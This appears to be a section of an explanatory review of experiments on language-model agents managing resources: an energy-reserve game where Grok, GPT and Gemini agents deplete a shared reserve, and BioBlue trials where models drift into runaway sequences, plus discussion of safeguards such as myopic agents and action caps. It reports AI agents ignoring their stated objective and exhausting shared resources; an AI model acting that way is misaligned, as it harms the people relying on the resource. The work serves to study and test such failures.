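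A planner that adds up the four households' losses would therefore preserve the reserve unless it was very impatient. Suppose it instead switched nothing off until the reserve ran out in round 14, then switched off 11 kWh a night for ever. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the discounted losses are about 108 kWh for that plan and 42 kWh for steady restraint. At 0.9, they are about 26 and 21 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed a planner of this kind, and it kept the gap at zero under both discount factors.

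They also calculated what four self-interested households would do if each responded as well as it could to the others. These households preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.94 or more, but at 0.9 they run it down, with a gap of 58%. They do so because of the externality described for the fishers, since a household that switches something off bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with three others. Even so, one household could save the reserve alone by going without 2.1 kWh a night, less than the 2.75 kWh it would lack after a collapse.

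Both calculations are approximate. Households in them must follow a fixed policy, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they need. The researchers also accepted a result as stable if no household could improve its position by more than about 5%.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of waste, because a planner that discounts the future should keep the reserve slightly below half full. When regrowth peaks at 10 kWh, Reed's rule from the fisheries example, ignoring wear, puts the best level 8% below half full at a discount factor of 0.95 and 17% below at 0.9. GPT's average gap of 13% in the 10 kWh condition is therefore weak evidence of overuse, but gaps of 39% to 72% are much too large for discounting to explain.

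### Impatience or a simple rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers, because the gaps resemble those of self-interested households with discount factors of about 0.9 to 0.92. They don't claim that the models contain such a discount factor, and they say limited planning or a poor understanding of regrowth could produce the same pattern.

The paper's published equations can be used to test a simpler explanation, which is not in the paper. Under this explanation, every household stores its whole surplus in its own battery, requests everything else it needs from the reserve, and switches nothing off while the reserve lasts. This rule requires no planning.

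| Peak regrowth | Grok-4.3 | Impatient households (discount factor 0.9) | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 13.5 kWh, need of 16.2 kWh | 72% | 19% | 72% |

In the first two conditions, impatient households and the simple rule produce the same gap, so Grok's results fit both. In the third, the two gaps differ widely, and Grok's result matches the simple rule, assuming the batteries start with the same charge as in the other conditions. The rule also matches Grok's results in the two conditions without scarcity, where neither shows a gap. So Grok's agents probably asked for whatever they needed each night and did not weigh the future at all.

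Grok's agents did reduce their energy use, but too late to save the reserve. With regrowth peaking at 9.17 kWh, the simple rule empties the reserve in round 14 and leaves the households about 112 kWh short over the rest of the run. The agents bought only 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have avoided using most of the remaining 84 kWh or so by switching things off.

GPT's agents were slightly more restrained, asking for about 6% less than the rule would over the first 12 rounds, and the reserve lasted until about round 20. Gemini's agents asked for a third more than the rule would, which they could do only by storing less in their own batteries. Presumably they put part of their surplus into the reserve and then drew it out again.

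This affects which remedy is likely to work. An agent that discounts the future heavily needs a different objective, but one that hasn't worked out that four requests of 2.75 kWh (11 kWh in total) exceed a regrowth of 9.17 kWh may only need to do the calculation or see a record of the falling reserve.

### More reasoning and shorter horizons

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested no safeguards, but they repeated the 9.17 kWh condition with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's gap fell from 46% to 10%. GPT's rose from 39% to 46%, a change that chance could explain, and Grok's stayed at 58%. Even Gemini's average reserve fell below half full at some point. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably make language models cooperate, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

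The experiment is also relevant to a proposed safeguard that makes agents short-sighted. An agent that looks only one step ahead is less able to carry out a long scheme against its designers. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that many short-sighted agents can together destroy a resource they will all need later. The lake example showed that a single short-sighted planner can do the same.

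The agents could not talk, watch one another or punish overuse, as human communities do to protect shared resources. Piatti and colleagues had found communication critical in GovSim, so the results may be a poor guide to how these models behave in groups that can do these things. The experiment also did not test groups that mixed different models.

### One model managing one resource

In other experiments, a single model must manage a resource or several needs over many steps. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four such tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. At every step, the model reads the current amounts and its reward for the last action, then replies with one or two whole numbers. The earlier steps stay in its context, the text it reads before replying.

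| Task | What the model decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | How many potatoes to harvest from a field that regrows | GPT-4o mini tended to take too few and Claude 3.5 Haiku too many |
| One need | How much to eat to keep one level near its target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two needs | How much of two foods to eat to keep two levels near their targets | Both repeatedly pushed one level far above its target |
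| Two stores with diminishing returns | How to divide up to 10 units between two stores | Both frequently gave everything to one store |

The potato task closely resembles the planner's job at the lake. The field holds at most 20 potatoes, and the model is told that a larger harvest now means less regrowth and that it should avoid large swings in consumption. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested enough to slow the regrowth but didn't destroy the field.

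GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then harvested less than it could have. From about step 34 to the end of one trial, it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 potatoes, an average of 3 per step. The figures for that trial suggest that the potatoes left in the field increased by about 40% per step, up to the limit of 20. At that rate, a full field could have supplied 5 potatoes at every step, because the remaining 15 would have grown back to 20. The model protected the resource by harvesting cautiously, but gave up about two fifths of the potatoes it could have taken.

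### Two needs at once

In the task with two needs, the model has a homeostatic objective. Each need has a level with a target of 100, and the reward falls if a level moves too far above or below it. Random changes push both levels up or down at every step. Food is unlimited, and the two needs don't affect each other, so the model can solve the task by raising each level when it is low and waiting when it is high.

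GPT-4o mini did this adequately for the first 41 steps of one trial. It then fed the second level at nearly every step, although that level was already above its target, and the level finished 227 units too high. In another trial, the model began in step 31 to eat 5 more units each time (15, 20, 25 and so on), with a few interruptions, until it reached 325 units in step 99. The second level ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100, while the first was only 3 units above.

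Claude 3.5 Haiku's published trial was much milder. For long stretches the model used only the amounts 0 and 7, which left the second level about 15 units too high.

The two-store task tests a concave objective. The model can hand out 10 units per step, and each store yields less reward per unit as it fills, so the best plan is to keep the two stores equally full. This is essentially the planner's problem of dividing a catch between two identical households.

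In one trial, the stores started at 110 and 120. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave more to the fuller store in the first step, to the emptier one in the second and to the fuller one again in the third. From the fourth step it shifted steadily towards the emptier store, dividing each step's 10 units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2, which brought the stores to 149 and 151. It should then have returned to equal shares, but it moved to 9–1 and then 10–0, and kept to 10–0 until the end. The first store received 966 of the 1,000 units.

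GPT-4o mini did much the same in a trial where the instructions explicitly stated that balancing the stores was beneficial. In six steps it went from a 5–5 split to 0–10 in favour of the store that was already fuller, and it never gave the other store anything again.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also list as a failure a trial in which Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 splits and finished with 659 and 571 units. If the reward from each store is the logarithm of its units, this division achieves 99.8% of the possible gain, so some of the listed failures hardly matter. The division that gave the first store 966 units achieves 75%.

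### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers, but the models were not raising their assigned score. Eating 325 units in one step made the reward worse, and the model's feedback showed this. The failures therefore differ from overshoot, because the task had a suitable objective and the model stopped following it.

The earlier results about concave and homeostatic objectives apply to a planner that maximises them. A language model that is only given a description of the objective in its instructions may do something else, especially after many steps, in which case a well-shaped objective doesn't help.

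Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four explanations:

- The model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent replies instead of following its instructions.
- Under uncertainty, it falls back on the assumption that more reward is always available from more of the same thing.
- Its training combined several goals by a weighted sum, which often makes it optimal to pursue one goal and neglect the rest.
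- A long and repetitive task shifts the model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour. They compare this to boredom or fatigue in people, but warn against taking the comparison literally.

The explanation that best fits the published trials is that the model copied the pattern of its own earlier actions. The amounts 15, 20, 25 and the divisions 5–5, 6–4, 7–3 are simple number sequences, and the model continued them after they had stopped making sense. In the trial with two stores, the sequence began as a sensible correction. A general tendency to maximise would not explain why GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target while the second rose by thousands. Maximising a weighted sum of the two needs doesn't explain this either, because food was unlimited and neglecting one need did not benefit the other.

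Copying alone doesn't explain all the results. In the trial that went wrong after 41 steps, the amounts varied irregularly between about 3 and 10, so the model wasn't repeating an exact sequence. It may have copied a looser pattern, since its last few replies before the failure had all been zero for the first need and 2 or 3 for the second. Both models also largely succeeded with one need, although their own replies filled the context there too. In a later abstract of *BioBlue*, copying has become the main hypothesis, but why it causes trouble only with several objectives remains open.

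Pihlakas and Kuriakose acknowledge that the model doesn't need its earlier replies to solve these tasks, because the instructions and current amounts are sufficient. Researchers could settle much of this by deleting the history and checking whether the drift disappears. If it did, developers could prevent it by showing the model only the current state, at least in tasks where the past doesn't matter. The agents in the energy experiment had no history to copy, and they failed differently, by asking for what they needed until the reserve was gone. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

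### How often the failures happen

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as systematic but do not report how many trials failed for each model and task. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that some trials succeeded to the end, and that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. They also say that the explicit hint about balancing the two stores notably improved performance, although some failures still occurred.

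The researchers prefer individual logs to average curves because the failures begin at different steps, and a model may favour the first store in one trial and the second in another, so the average could look balanced. This is a good reason not to average the amounts, but the researchers could still set a limit, such as 50 units above the target, and report how many of the ten trials exceeded it. Without such counts, readers can't tell whether the hint halved the failure rate or nearly eliminated it, or whether one model is safer than the other.

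With only ten trials, even exact counts would leave considerable uncertainty. A model that passed all ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Trial length also matters, because a test that stopped after 40 steps would have recorded a success in the trial that went wrong at step 42.

Other work supports the claim that models can fail late in a long task. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business and manages stock, orders, prices and daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in loops, and they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and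 when the model's context filled up, and they did not report a drift towards maximising one quantity.

Pihlakas has also built eight gridworld tests in which agents have to meet several needs, avoid exhausting resources and share them with others. The gridworlds add movement and other agents, while BioBlue reduces the same problems to a few numbers, which makes each mistake easier to find.

The models in BioBlue date from 2024, so the results are poor evidence about how often newer models fail. The energy experiment used newer models, but two of the three were small, inexpensive versions.

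### What a test of the safeguards would need

Neither experiment gave a language model the job of maximising a whole group's welfare. The energy agents each acted for one household, and the planner that preserved the reserve was a calculation by the researchers, not a language model. BioBlue's models managed a field or a pair of needs that no one else shared. Karten and colleagues' tax planner maximises a sum over a hundred workers, but income, unlike a fish stock, doesn't disappear for good after one bad year. Heitzig and Potham's gridworld had only one human.

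Direct tests of the safeguards are also rare. BioBlue tested concave and homeostatic objectives by describing them to the model and showing it the rewards, but did not train a model on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on concave objectives would make balancing the best strategy, but this remains a hypothesis. Neither experiment tried a quantiliser, an aspiration, a limit on the probability of collapse or a filter that blocks actions from which recovery is impossible.

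The energy experiment would be a convenient way to test some of these limits. If a controller capped each household's draw at 2.2 kWh a night, the reserve would last indefinitely, even if every agent followed the simple rule and asked for all it needed, because regrowth peaks at 9.17 kWh. Each household would get 0.55 kWh less than it needed each night. In BioBlue, a similar controller could reject any meal that would raise a level well above its target. The model could not then have reached 11,000 units, however long it continued its sequence.

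Controls like these look easy because the designers of these small worlds know the exact target level, regrowth rate and reserve size, and the agents read the correct amounts at every step. A planner for a real fishery would have to estimate all of this. If regrowth were 20% slower than the designers believed, households drawing 2.2 kWh each would empty the reserve by round 17. A limit of 1.75 kWh would allow for that error, but it would leave each household 1 kWh short every night, even if the original estimate had been right.
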